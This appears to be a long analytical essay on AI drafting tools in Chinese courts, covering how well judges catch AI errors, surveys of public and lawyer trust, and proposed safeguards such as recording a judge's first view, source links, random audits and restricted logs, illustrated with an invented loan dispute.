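A benchmark measures how often a model's answers are right. Oversight depends on what people do with the wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are correct, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the judge catches and repairs, and *w* the share of correct drafts that the judge makes wrong. The share of judgments that end up wrong is then:

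(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *a* × *w*

A model that scores higher on a benchmark can still lead to more wrong judgments if judges check its drafts less carefully. Suppose 90% of a model's drafts are correct, and judges catch 60% of the bad ones and spoil none of the good ones. Then 4% of judgments are wrong. If the court installs a better model with 95% correct drafts, but judges come to trust it, read less closely and catch only 10% of the bad drafts, 4.5% of judgments are wrong. These figures are invented, and a better model may just as easily leave fewer errors, but a court cannot find out which has happened by testing the model alone.

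The experiments in Los Angeles and Pakistan come closer to measuring *c*, because they test what people produce with the tool. But average accuracy can rise even when *c* is low, if the model is usually right. To measure *c*, researchers would have to give judges drafts that contain known mistakes and count how many remain uncorrected. The drafts would need to include ordinary mistakes, such as an omitted message or the wrong article, as well as invented cases, which a search can expose.

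The result would hold only for the conditions of the test. A judge who catches most mistakes in a quiet month may catch far fewer in December, when courts hurry to close cases before the annual count.

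## What the public, litigants and lawyers think

None of those tests measured whether the people who receive a judgment accept a program's part in it. The earliest detailed evidence on this dates from late 2019 and early 2020, several years before Shenzhen's courts had a language model. Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, surveyed 1,050 internet users through the research company Qualtrics and interviewed 114 people picked at random from the clients of a legal aid clinic in Shanghai.

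### Internet users and legal aid seekers in 2020

The internet users liked the idea of technology in the legal system. Nearly 90% were interested in having a machine predict the outcome of their own disputes, and 87.7% thought big data and machine learning would make legal outcomes more determinate (roughly, easier to predict from the law and the facts). But when Chen and Li asked whom they would trust if a lawyer and an algorithm disagreed, only about a quarter chose the algorithm. These answers are compatible, since people can want a machine's prediction without trusting it over a lawyer's.

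| | Internet users | Legal aid seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard that courts publish judgments online | 88.1% | 40% (46 of 114) |
| Thought this raised public confidence in justice | 90.8% | 75% (83 of 110) |
| Would trust the lawyer over the program | 56.0% | 48% (49 of 103) |
| Would trust the program over the lawyer | 26.0% | 19% (20 of 103) |
| Undecided between lawyer and program | 18.0% | 33% (34 of 103) |

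The two groups differed most in what they had heard about. Only 103 answers came from the clinic, so the seven-point gap in trust in the program could easily be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the larger share of undecided people there. Many of the clinic's clients were older, and they were talking to an interviewer, which makes it easier to answer "it depends".

Neither group is representative of the country. Among the internet users surveyed, 93% lived in cities, compared with 74% of all Chinese internet users at the time, and fewer than 1% were 60 or older. Chen and Li weighted the answers to correct for this and got much the same results. They also let people decline to answer, because earlier research suggested that Chinese respondents with unorthodox opinions tend to keep quiet rather than lie.

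At the clinic, people who preferred the lawyer often said that a lawyer could consider their whole situation or that they wanted someone to talk to. One young woman said, "Software is, after all, one-way". Some who preferred the program mainly distrusted lawyers; another woman said they "can be bought". An elderly woman with a family dispute trusted the software because she believed the state had developed it and must have approved it.

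These answers reflect opinions of lawyers at least as much as opinions of software. Someone who thinks lawyers betray their clients may trust a program more than a lawyer and still want a human judge. The answers to Chen and Li's question are therefore only indirect evidence of what people think about AI in a judge's work.

Money also mattered. Chen and Li asked whether people would still hire a lawyer if a computer had already drafted their complaint. Of the 111 who answered, 43 would, 28 would not, and 40 said it depended. One man's contract dispute was worth at most 6,000 yuan, and another client expected a lawyer to ask for 5,000 yuan upfront, so people with claims that small would often get no help without software.

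Chen and Li see a political drawback in this. Chinese lawyers and activists have sometimes brought together clients with the same grievance and used their cases to press for a change in the law. If each of these people can file a claim alone by telephone, they never meet the lawyer or each other. The argument is plausible, but the interviews give it limited support, because most of those who answered would hire a lawyer in at least some circumstances. Chen told Judicature International that he and Li did not think it was happening on a massive scale. A more immediate harm may be to litigants, who would have nobody to notice what the software had left out.

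### Fewer than one in five

A more recent survey of Chinese internet users seems much less encouraging for the courts. According to 21st Century Business Herald's *调研显示：超八成用户在金融、司法领域不信任AI* (2026), 17.64% of respondents were willing to trust AI in the judicial field and 18.42% in financial services, compared with 67.47% in education and 68.51% in daily life. Research centres at the University of International Business and Economics and Renmin University published the survey in May 2026, and 第一财经 gives its title as the 2025 report on what Chinese internet users think of AI.

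According to the newspaper's headline, over 80% of users do not trust AI in finance and justice. This overstates the figures, because 60.71% of respondents described themselves as "half-believing, half-doubting" about AI models in general. These respondents may not actively distrust AI in court, even if they declined to say they trusted it.

The two press reports don't give the number of respondents, the survey dates or the exact question. The wording matters because "the judicial field" could mean a chatbot that explains how to file a claim, a program that drafts a judge's reasons, or a system that sentences defendants. If the survey asked people to tick the areas on a list where they would trust AI, some may have left "judicial" unticked because they had never thought about courts, rather than because they distrusted AI there.

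Still, the difference between 18% and 69% is large, and both figures come from the same respondents, so a general dislike of AI can't explain it. In other surveys, too, the Chinese public is favourable to the technology. IT之家's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which 84% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products and services, and a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which 72% said they trusted AI. People who are happy to ask a chatbot for a recipe evidently want more from a court, where a mistake is more serious and harder to undo.

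The 88% figure from 2020 and the 18% figure from 2025 measure different attitudes, so they do not show that support for court technology fell. The first is the share who expected technology to make outcomes more determinate, and the second is the share who were willing to trust AI. A person could expect a program to be predictable and still not trust it, because it could be predictably wrong. The closest 2020 figure to the trust question is the 26% who would have believed an algorithm over a lawyer, but that question concerned private advice. The technology also changed between the surveys. Chen and Li's respondents were thinking of prediction software, at a time when few people had used a language model.

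Liu Zhuang told 第一财经 that some of the public's distrust may come from people mistakenly imagining an AI judge rather than a program that drafts reasons. This may be true of some respondents, but the published survey results don't show how many because they don't distinguish between the two uses. People could also understand the system and still be uneasy about it, as Liu is about it echoing bias.

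### Lawyers use AI every day

Legal professionals look far more enthusiastic at first sight. In 2025 the legal publisher LexisNexis surveyed 404 of them on the Chinese mainland, and Caixin Global reports that 88% used AI tools at work, 20 percentage points more than a year earlier. Among company lawyers, compliance officers and risk managers, the figure was 86%. For its 2026 survey of just over 400 people, LexisNexis itself reports that 99% used generative AI.

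LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers and benefits if each lawyer believes that all the others already use them, so it matters how the company found its respondents. Neither account explains this. If lawyers who used AI were twice as likely to answer the questionnaire as those who didn't, a result of 88% would correspond to a true figure of about 79% (2 × 0.79 / (2 × 0.79 + 0.21) ≈ 0.88). Most lawyers therefore probably do use AI, even if the survey exaggerates how many.

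The figures don't show how often lawyers use AI or how much they rely on it. A lawyer who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email and one who drafts every contract with it may both count as users. Lawyers may also use AI without trusting it. LexisNexis writes that the profession's attention is moving from what AI can do to whether it deserves trust. Wolters Kluwer's *Legal industry leaders in China explore compliance, ethics and trust risks* (2026) similarly reports that many organisations lack confidence that they can manage the risks and that legal leaders want strong human oversight. Wolters Kluwer also sells legal software, but a seller has less reason to exaggerate its customers' doubts than their enthusiasm, unless it also sells products that address those doubts.

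A lawyer can reasonably use AI routinely and still reject an AI judge. The lawyer knows the case, chooses when to use the program, and can discard a draft, so the client may never see its mistakes. A litigant doesn't choose the court's software and can't discard a ruling, and an appeal takes time and money. Litigants may also want a judge who has listened, even if a program would have reached the same result, whereas a contract clause that protects the client is good whoever wrote it.

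A subheading in Caixin Global's report on the LexisNexis survey said that the technology "still can't replace a judge". This was the editors' summary. LexisNexis's published figures concern lawyers' own work, so they don't show how many lawyers would object if a judge used the same kind of program to draft the reasoning in their client's case.

### A robot judge and a judge with a program

An experiment could separate objections to AI deciding cases from objections to judges using AI. In an invented example, researchers give 900 people the same judgment in the dispute over late machine parts, in which the supplier loses 80,000 yuan. They randomly assign the readers to three equal groups. The first group is told that a judge decided the case and wrote the reasons, the second that a judge decided and a model drafted the reasons, and the third that a model did both. Suppose the average fairness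 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are 5.0, 4.6 and 3.4. AI drafting then lowers the average rating by 0.4 points, and letting the model decide as well lowers it by another 1.2. A survey that asks only about "AI in the judicial field" would mix the two effects.

The researchers could also vary whether the supplier won, whether it had a hearing and whether the judge had changed the draft. If readers rated a judge who used a model almost as highly as a judge alone, Liu's explanation would be more plausible. If they rated that judge nearly as badly as the machine, the court couldn't solve the problem by explaining that the judge decides.

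Even a good experiment of this kind would leave something out, because reading about a supplier who lost 80,000 yuan is very different from losing the money. Chen and Li's internet users who had been through a lawsuit were generally satisfied with how it ended, and their impressions of the law were much like everyone else's. This is reassuring about litigants in general, but a mostly satisfied group reveals little about those who lost badly. One man at the clinic, who had been pursuing a case against the government for eight years through appeals and petitions, told the interviewers that "Courts are rigged from start to finish." An opinion poll can't show whether he had a bad case or knew something about the courts that people without a case had no occasion to learn.

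Litigants' experience of drafting tools is even harder to study. Judges don't have to disclose that a model helped draft a judgment, so most litigants who have received one of these judgments probably don't know it. A satisfaction survey in Shenzhen would record what they think of the judgment, their treatment and the result, but not whether they accept the use of AI. To find that out, researchers would have to tell some litigants about the model and then ask again, and telling them might change how fair the judgment seems.

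### Trust and trustworthiness

Surveys measure how much people trust a court and its software. Trustworthiness is a separate quality that depends on whether the court and its software are accurate, treat people equally and correct their mistakes. A court could therefore raise trust with a good advertising campaign without changing any of its judgments.

Zhang and Xu (2025) use the term "consistency-acceptability divergence" for the gap between how consistent language models are and how far society accepts them. They think consistency has both good and bad effects, so the public isn't necessarily wrong to be less accepting. For example, a model might consistently give longer sentences when the text named a higher court, as GLM-4 tended to do, and people would be right to reject it.

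People can also trust a program too much. Many Chinese courthouses have terminals in the lobby that estimate a person's chance of winning, show how much money and time a lawsuit takes and how it can damage relationships, and in some cases write the complaint. Chen and Li describe a newspaper report about a Mr Zhang, who represented a company at a court in Beijing's Fangshan district. The terminal estimated that his company would probably lose, and he asked for mediation straight away. He was delighted and said the machine made it unnecessary to consult a lawyer.

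Mr Zhang had good reason to be delighted only if the terminal's estimate was sound. Li told Judicature International that the terminals are said to base their figures on the nature of the dispute and judgments in similar cases. In the same interview, Chen said judges had generally been unimpressed by software that searches for similar cases, because it found cases of the right broad type that weren't close enough to help. If the terminal had the same weakness, Mr Zhang may have given up a claim he could have won.

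High accuracy wouldn't settle the matter either. Shitong Qiao, the law professor who interviewed them, mentioned a study he had co-supervised in which a program correctly predicted the outcomes of about 80% of Chinese administrative cases. If the government won 80% of those cases, a program that always predicted a government victory would be just as accurate, and its predictions would discourage every citizen from suing.

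Chen explained that he and Li wanted to know how much weight people give such predictions, regardless of their accuracy. This matters because public confidence affects whether people go to court and accept the result. Chen and Li suggest that a seemingly objective forecast can persuade people to settle without the pressure that judges have sometimes put on them. But a wrong forecast that looks scientific may do more harm than pressure from a judge, because litigants can at least recognise the pressure.

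Litigants can better judge whether a court is trustworthy when they can read its decisions, and most people in both of Chen and Li's groups thought online publication raised confidence. They answered before publication fell sharply, but a middle-aged man at the clinic was already sceptical. He said that "Disclosure is conditional" and that some cases could not be published.

Liu wants more judgments online because he thinks letting the public supervise the courts is the most important way to maintain trust. But publication can also lower trust. Qiao recalled that after the case of a woman in Xuzhou caused an outcry, people found hundreds of old judgments about kidnapped women and saw how light the sentences had been. Those readers probably trusted the courts less afterwards, but they had better grounds for their opinion than someone who trusts a program because they assume the state approved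 it.

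## Design proposals for keeping people in charge

In their 2022 paper on intelligent justice, Nyu Wang and Michael Yuan Tian consider how China's investment in court AI could make the courts both more efficient and more legitimate. They divide the pilot projects into those that speed up rote work, such as transcription and document review, and more ambitious ones that assist directly with decisions. The Thai government lawyer Natthakan Khamyang summarises their account of the reforms in *บทบาทและความรับผิดของ AI ในกระบวนการยุติธรรม* (2025), a study of AI in Chinese justice. The account largely emphasises a shortage of judges. Between 1978 and 2015, cases grew more than thirtyfold while the number of judges roughly tripled. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court limited judges to 39% of court staff, and by 2017 their number had fallen from over 200,000 to about 120,000.

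This history makes design harder, because any safeguard that takes up a judge's time works against one of the main reasons for buying the software.

Wang and Tian's other work describes what they want to protect. In *Robot judges and AI systems in China's courts and public security agencies*, a post about their book chapter, Nyu Wang lists concerns about the replacement of human decision-makers at trial, data privacy, fairness, public participation and human values. In an earlier paper, Wang argues that court AI must represent human values and include public participation to serve the public good. In *The Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Decision Making*, Xu (2022) groups Chinese scholars' objections under four similar headings: the judge's role as the person who decides, the legitimacy of the power, the attribution of fault and the achievement of justice.

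These are aims, and a court could claim to meet most of them with a satisfaction survey and a chatbot. A design has to specify a change in what somebody can see or do, and published proposals for China rarely go into that much detail. Several fairly obvious designs are supported only by inference from research on how the software fails, and no Chinese court appears to have published a test of any of them.

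### Sorting tasks by how much judgment they need

*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) makes the most elaborate proposal. A routing program sends procedural tasks to a fast, uniform track and tasks that require value judgments to a track where AI agents deliberate as judge, lawyer and jury. People can use an interface to adjust the values applied in the deliberation. A "shadow jury" and a rapid correction mechanism are then meant to catch mistakes.

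The tracks reflect the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality, the search for efficient and calculable means, and value rationality, action based on beliefs about what is right. The idea of deliberation comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reconcile such demands by reasoning with each other as equals. If one language model plays every part instead, the litigants still haven't spoken, and a fact missing from the file will be missing from every argument.

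Zhang and Xu haven't tested the framework, and some of the evidence behind it is weak. The 35% they report as trust in AI that supports judicial decisions seems to measure trust in the judicial system as a whole. For sentencing recommendations, they cite the error rate of legal research tools, which don't recommend sentences. Their surveys do show that many lawyers use AI for research and contract review, and 96% of respondents in one survey thought AI should not represent clients in court. That supports treating tasks differently, but it doesn't show that a program can sort them.

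Zhuhao Wang suggested a simpler division, based on a case's importance. He thought AI couldn't replace judges in major cases but could eventually decide minor ones alone, such as disputes over online purchases. He said 70% accuracy would be "great" in minor cases, although that means a 30% error rate, compared with the 10–20% he estimated for human judges. Some buyers might accept more errors in exchange for a one-click decision if they could easily ask a judge to review it. He also thought the SPC was aggressively researching AI judging, whatever it said in public about assistance, so where to draw the line is a practical question.

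Dividing the questions within each case between software and judges would be safer than dividing cases by type. Khamyang reports that Chinese courts have treated dangerous driving, small loans and requests for government information as simple enough for software to fill in a judgment template with one click. But even a small loan case can depend on whether a witness is lying. In such a case, software can calculate the interest and check whether the contract has a date. The judge should decide whether the lender really handed over the cash, and the software should only collect the material for that decision.

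The main danger is that the router sends a difficult case to the quick track. If 20,000 of 100,000 civil cases are difficult and the router misses 5% of them, 1,000 difficult cases get less attention than they need. A court could test the router by having experienced judges sort a few hundred files independently, then counting the difficult ones the router missed. The court should also let either party move a case to the fuller track.

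### A first view before the suggestion

The anchoring effect that Wu and Lin observed in prosecutors suggests that judges should form a view before the system displays a suggestion. The judge would first enter the likely result, the main reason for it, and the fact most likely to change it.

The judge's view can be independent only if the judge forms it before seeing the system's summary and list of disputed points, which is earlier than the stage at which judges enter a result in Shenzhen's drafting function. Forming this view takes a few minutes in a loan claim with ten pages of evidence. In a company dispute with thousands of pages, it could take days, and the court would lose much of the time it hoped to save. A reasonable compromise is to give the judge the index and search function from the start, since these point to documents without interpreting them, and to hold back the summary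 until then.

Researchers could test the rule that judges must record their own view before seeing the AI's suggestion. They would give judges old case files with reliable answers and make some of the suggestions deliberately wrong. Half the judges would follow the rule, and the others would see the suggestion first. The researchers should report results separately for good and bad suggestions, because a rule that made judges resist every suggestion equally would appear to work very well if only the bad ones were counted.

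### Arguments for both outcomes

Having judges form their own view first does not correct their mistakes, which Liu and Li's "echo of bias" may conceal. One inference from their hypothesis is that the model could prepare the case for each side without information about which side the judge favours. The closest published proposal to this is Zhang and Xu's panel of agents.

Two well-written arguments could be worse than one, because a capable model can generate a persuasive argument for a hopeless claim. The evidence is the useful part, because if one argument relies on a bank transfer that is missing from the other, the judge knows to examine that transfer. So the system could list only the evidence and legal provisions for each outcome.

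The court must also avoid arguing a party's case for them. Under article 193 of the Civil Code, a judge may not apply the limitation period on their own initiative. If a lender sues too late and the borrower doesn't notice, a model used to find the borrower's best argument would probably identify the limitation defence, and the judge would then know about a defence that only the borrower may raise. The system therefore has to leave out such defences until a party relies on them. The judge should let both parties respond to any other new point before using it.

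Researchers could test the design by comparing judges who get a one-sided draft with judges who get both lists, and counting how many mistaken first views each group corrects. They should also count the correct first views that judges give up, because some people can talk themselves out of the right answer.

### Sources, and what the draft leaves out

Shenzhen's court says judges can already trace the law in a draft to its source. They should be able to trace the facts too, so that a sentence such as "the borrower received 200,000 yuan" links to the bank record. This design has better support than most, from an experiment by Worledge and colleagues in Los Angeles, although they didn't isolate the effect of highlighting the source passages.

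Links from a summary to its sources can't show judges what the summary left out. The system could therefore also list the parts of the file that the summary doesn't use, starting with those that mention a disputed date, amount or person. Many entries will be irrelevant, and judges will stop reading the list if it is too long. A page full of links also looks as though somebody has already checked it, which may make readers less likely to check it themselves.

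A court could test source links by giving judges drafts, with and without links, that contain three kinds of mistake: a source that doesn't exist, a real source that doesn't support the sentence, and an omitted document that changes the result. Links should help most with the first two. They might also make judges miss more omissions, and the court should check for this before it buys the feature.

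### Departing from an alert

In the courts that Luo studied, judges had to justify departures to their superiors. Khamyang repeats a claim that judges in Beijing have had to consult AI in every case since July 2022 and explain any disagreement in writing. This is weak evidence of current practice, because the claim comes from a secondary account and fits badly with the right to decline AI set out in the SPC's Opinions of December 2022.

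According to Khamyang's study, a prosecutor using the 206 System who orders an arrest when the program recommends against it may have to give reasons or answer for the decision later. This pressure to follow the program protects the suspect. Letting judges and prosecutors always depart from the program's recommendations without consequences would remove that protection. In criminal cases, it makes sense to require more explanation for departures that are worse for the defendant. This doesn't work in most civil disputes, where whatever one party gains the other loses.

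One can infer from Luo's fieldwork and the Opinions that only the judge should see the alert. A judge who departs from the usual result would give the reason in the judgment, and the court would not count departures in appraisals. An industry insider told Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China’s Legal System?* (2017) that lawyers can already cite a similar case in court and make the judge explain why the result should differ. As with the alert, the judge has to give a reason, but does so in public and to a lawyer who has no say in the judge's promotion.

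A corrupt judge could close the alert, as supporters of supervision will point out, so the design needs audits by people who don't appraise the judge. A court could test how being watched affects judges by randomly choosing which alerts their superiors also see. If judges change their drafts much more often when a superior is watching, and independent readers don't think the changed rulings are better, the alerts are producing obedience.

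### Telling the parties

In their summary for the University of Cologne, Wu and Lin say that transparency "isn't optional". They object to algorithms that courts keep closed because of companies' trade secrets, and want any country adopting such tools to weigh them against the right to a fair defence. The SPC judge Liu Guixiang also listed a lack of transparency among the risks of court AI, along with bias and privacy leaks (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*).

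Most litigants don't need to see an AI tool's code to check its output. A borrower, for example, can read the summary of his file and see whether it mentions his repayment. A court could tell the parties at filing which tools it uses, and name them again in the judgment. Before the hearing, it could send both parties the summary and the list of disputed points and give them a week to propose corrections. If an alert or a sentencing recommendation played a part in the decision, the parties should also see the cases the tool used for comparison.

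A right to refuse is harder to arrange. A debtor could use it to delay a case, and in a court that has replaced staff with software, an honest litigant who refuses might have to wait much longer. A narrower right would avoid most of these problems by letting a party who disputes something the program produced have a judge reconsider that point from the original documents.

Disclosing the use of AI may reduce trust in the court. Zhang and Xu report that, in an American experiment with 1,800 participants, people trusted judges who had help from AI less than judges who relied on their own expertise (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025, *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*). *How to Strengthen Trust in Digital Transformation of the Court Systems?*, a study of Chinese courts, separates cognitive trust from affective trust. A notice that AI was used may give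 litigants better grounds for judging the court but make them less comfortable with it.

Another risk is that the right mostly helps people who already have lawyers. Liu Zifan's article on the 206 System recommends strengthening the parties' ability to litigate, so Liu would presumably want help for people without lawyers. A court testing the scheme should count the corrections that judges accepted and record who proposed them. If nearly all came from lawyers, the court should give unrepresented litigants someone to read the summary with them.

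### Logs and random audits

Zhuhao Wang said that the Supreme People's Court was hiring engineers partly because it needed to audit court technology itself and could no longer rely entirely on companies. Engineers can check whether a system has kept its records properly, but someone who knows the law has to read the case file to find out whether judges are really making the decisions.

The sample can be small if the aim is only to find out whether a problem exists. If a share *p* of judgments contains a serious uncorrected error, the chance that a random sample of *n* judgments includes at least one is:

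1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of judgments contain such an error, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the court decides ten thousand cases or a million. Measuring the error rate requires a larger sample. If 20 judgments in a sample of 1,000 contain such an error, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%. At four hours per file, reading 1,000 files takes 4,000 hours, which is a year's work for two judges.

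The sample must be random, because auditors who read only cases that triggered an alert or led to an appeal will miss mistakes that the software did not flag and the losing party found convincing. Auditors should also read the file before they see the draft, for the same reason that a judge should record a first view. To test the auditors, a court could slip in files with known mistakes and count how many they find.

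These details are inferences from weaknesses in the existing statistics. The choice of auditor is more political. A panel made up of retired judges from another province, a practising lawyer and an engineer would have less reason to protect the court than its own managers do, though in China an official body would still have to appoint them.

### Who helps to design the system

Nyu Wang and Zhuhao Wang both want more people involved. Nyu Wang's work calls for public participation, while Zhuhao Wang emphasises the role of judges. He pointed out that the engineers who help design sentencing systems haven't studied law, and said a smart court should reflect "the wisdom of its judges". Shenzhen went some way towards this by having judges develop and test its system.

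When Nyu Wang asked him about lawyers, he said their opportunities were relatively limited. His best example was the law firm Tiantong, which built a search system for judgments that he thought was better in some ways than the official one. The firm's work on AI dropped sharply after the death of Jiang Yong, the leader who had driven it.

Litigants know what happened before the case file existed, so they could notice omissions from the system's summary that judges can't. A court could pay people whose cases have ended to read the summary of their own case and mark what is missing. Losing parties will tend to regard every omission as decisive, so both sides should do this separately, and a judge who didn't hear the case should decide which complaints are justified. The court can end these reviews if they reveal no real omissions that the judges who tested the system had missed.

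### A loan of 200,000 yuan

Courts began using AI assistance in loan disputes early on. According to Khamyang's summary of Wang and Tian, an assistant in Hangzhou called Xiao Zhi summarised the arguments in private-loan cases, evaluated the evidence and proposed a ruling during the hearing, so a judge could deal with a case in 30 minutes. An invented case of this kind shows how the safeguards would work together.

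Ms Tang sues a former colleague, Mr Hao, for 200,000 yuan. She has his signed IOU for that amount and a record of a bank transfer of 180,000 yuan on the same day. She says she gave him the other 20,000 in cash. He says she kept it back as the first year's interest. Under article 670 of the Civil Code, a lender may not deduct interest in advance. If she does, the borrower has to repay only what he received, with interest on that amount. The file also contains 60 pages of chat messages. On page 41, the day after the transfer, Tang wrote: "This year's interest is taken care of, so you only need to think about next year's."

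The rules give the people involved different access:

| Record | Judge | Tang and Hao | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's summary and list of unused documents | Sees them after recording a first view | See them before the hearing and can propose corrections | Compares them with the file |
| Judge's first view | Writes it and may change it freely | Can't see it | Sees it without the judge's name, if the case is in the sample |
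| Evidence for each outcome | Uses it to prepare the hearing | See it and can respond | Checks whether it was complete |
| Alert and comparison cases | May depart, with reasons in the judgment | See them and can dispute the comparison | Checks whether the cases were really similar |
| Log of use | Sees own entries | Receive a list of the tools used | Sees the entries for sampled cases |

At filing, the program classifies the case as simple because there is an IOU and a bank record. A fixed rule then moves it to the fuller track because the amounts in the two documents differ. Tang and Hao both receive a notice that the court uses AI to summarise files and compare cases.

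The judge reads the complaint, the defence, the IOU and the bank record. Her first view is that Hao owes 200,000 yuan, because he signed for it and colleagues sometimes lend each other cash. She notes that evidence of an agreement about deducting interest would change her mind. She then opens the summary, which describes the chats as friendly messages about repayment. The list of unused documents includes page 41 and eleven other messages that mention money, but she doesn't open page 41.

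Hao has no lawyer, but he remembers the message and reports that the summary leaves it out. The judge reads the message. For 200,000 yuan, the program now lists the IOU and Hao's long silence about the missing money; for 180,000, it lists the transfer, the message and article 670. At the hearing, the judge asks Tang where the cash came from. Tang says she kept it at home and can't show a withdrawal.

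The judge decides to award 180,000 yuan. She gets an alert that courts awarded the full amount of the IOU in nine out of ten similar cases. She closes it and explains in the judgment why she believes Hao about the deduction. Tang can challenge that explanation on appeal. Tang may be right, since the message could refer to interest on an earlier loan. If she can prove that, the appeal court can correct the result.

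Months later, an auditor draws the case at random and reads the file. The auditor can't change the judgment, but can see that the summary left out an important message and that a litigant, not the judge, noticed the omission. The developers then check other loan cases where the IOU and the transfer don't match.

Had Hao ignored the notice, nobody would have pointed to page 41, and the judge would probably have awarded 200,000 yuan. Many debtors never respond to a lawsuit, as in most of the Los Angeles cases that Worledge and colleagues examined. The court needs a stricter rule for defendants who don't appear, such as requiring the judge to open every unused document that mentions the disputed sum.

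### Where the safeguards conflict

Recording a first view before seeing the program's material protects judges from its influence, but it may also make them defend their own mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 first views are wrong. Without a written record, judges who see the program's material correct half of the wrong views and abandon 5% of the right ones. That leaves ten wrong views and adds four, for 14 wrong judgments. Now suppose that writing the view down makes judges more stubborn, so they correct only a fifth of the wrong views and abandon 1% of the right ones. Then 16 wrong views remain and about one right view turns wrong, for a total of about 17. In this example, the safeguard prevents most of the errors the program would introduce but makes the court less accurate overall.

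These figures are invented, and with a worse program the record could easily do more good than harm. Courts can reduce the stubbornness by leaving the first view out of judges' performance appraisals and never asking judges why they changed it. It may also help if judges write down what would change their minds. The judge in the loan case had named the kind of evidence that Hao then showed her.

Logs create a more serious conflict. An auditor needs them to check whether judges read what they sign. A court president could use the same logs to see which judges hesitate, dismiss alerts or change their minds in sensitive cases. If judges expect that, they will enter whatever looks safest as their first view, and the record will be useless to the auditor as well. A litigant who obtained a judge's first view might also claim that the judge had decided the case before the hearing.

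One solution is for a body outside the court to keep the detailed log, remove judges' names, and release entries only for random audits or formal complaints. The system should record everyone who opens the log, and the court president would receive only totals for the whole court. This would reduce accountability somewhat, since a judge who signs every draft unread could go unnoticed for years. It also depends on the outside body showing restraint. Papagianneas's work on the Jiangxi and Yibin platforms gives little reason to expect that superiors would leave such a record alone. If a court can't credibly restrict access, it would do better to collect less data and rely more on auditors who read finished files.

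Openness can also make the system easier to manipulate. A lender who knows exactly what the program extracts for its summary can write a complaint to suit it. Courts can limit this risk by showing the parties what the program produced but not the instructions it follows.

Judges also need time for these safeguards. If recording a view, comparing the evidence, checking sources and answering corrections take 30 minutes per case, a judge with Shenzhen's average of 744 cases would spend 372 hours on them, almost a fifth of a 2,000-hour year. If only the 144 most difficult cases get the full treatment, the figure falls to 72 hours, which is much more realistic, but the safeguards then depend heavily on whether the program has sorted the cases correctly. Giving the full treatment to a random one in 20 of the 600 "simple" cases would take another 15 hours and let the court estimate how many were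 misclassified.
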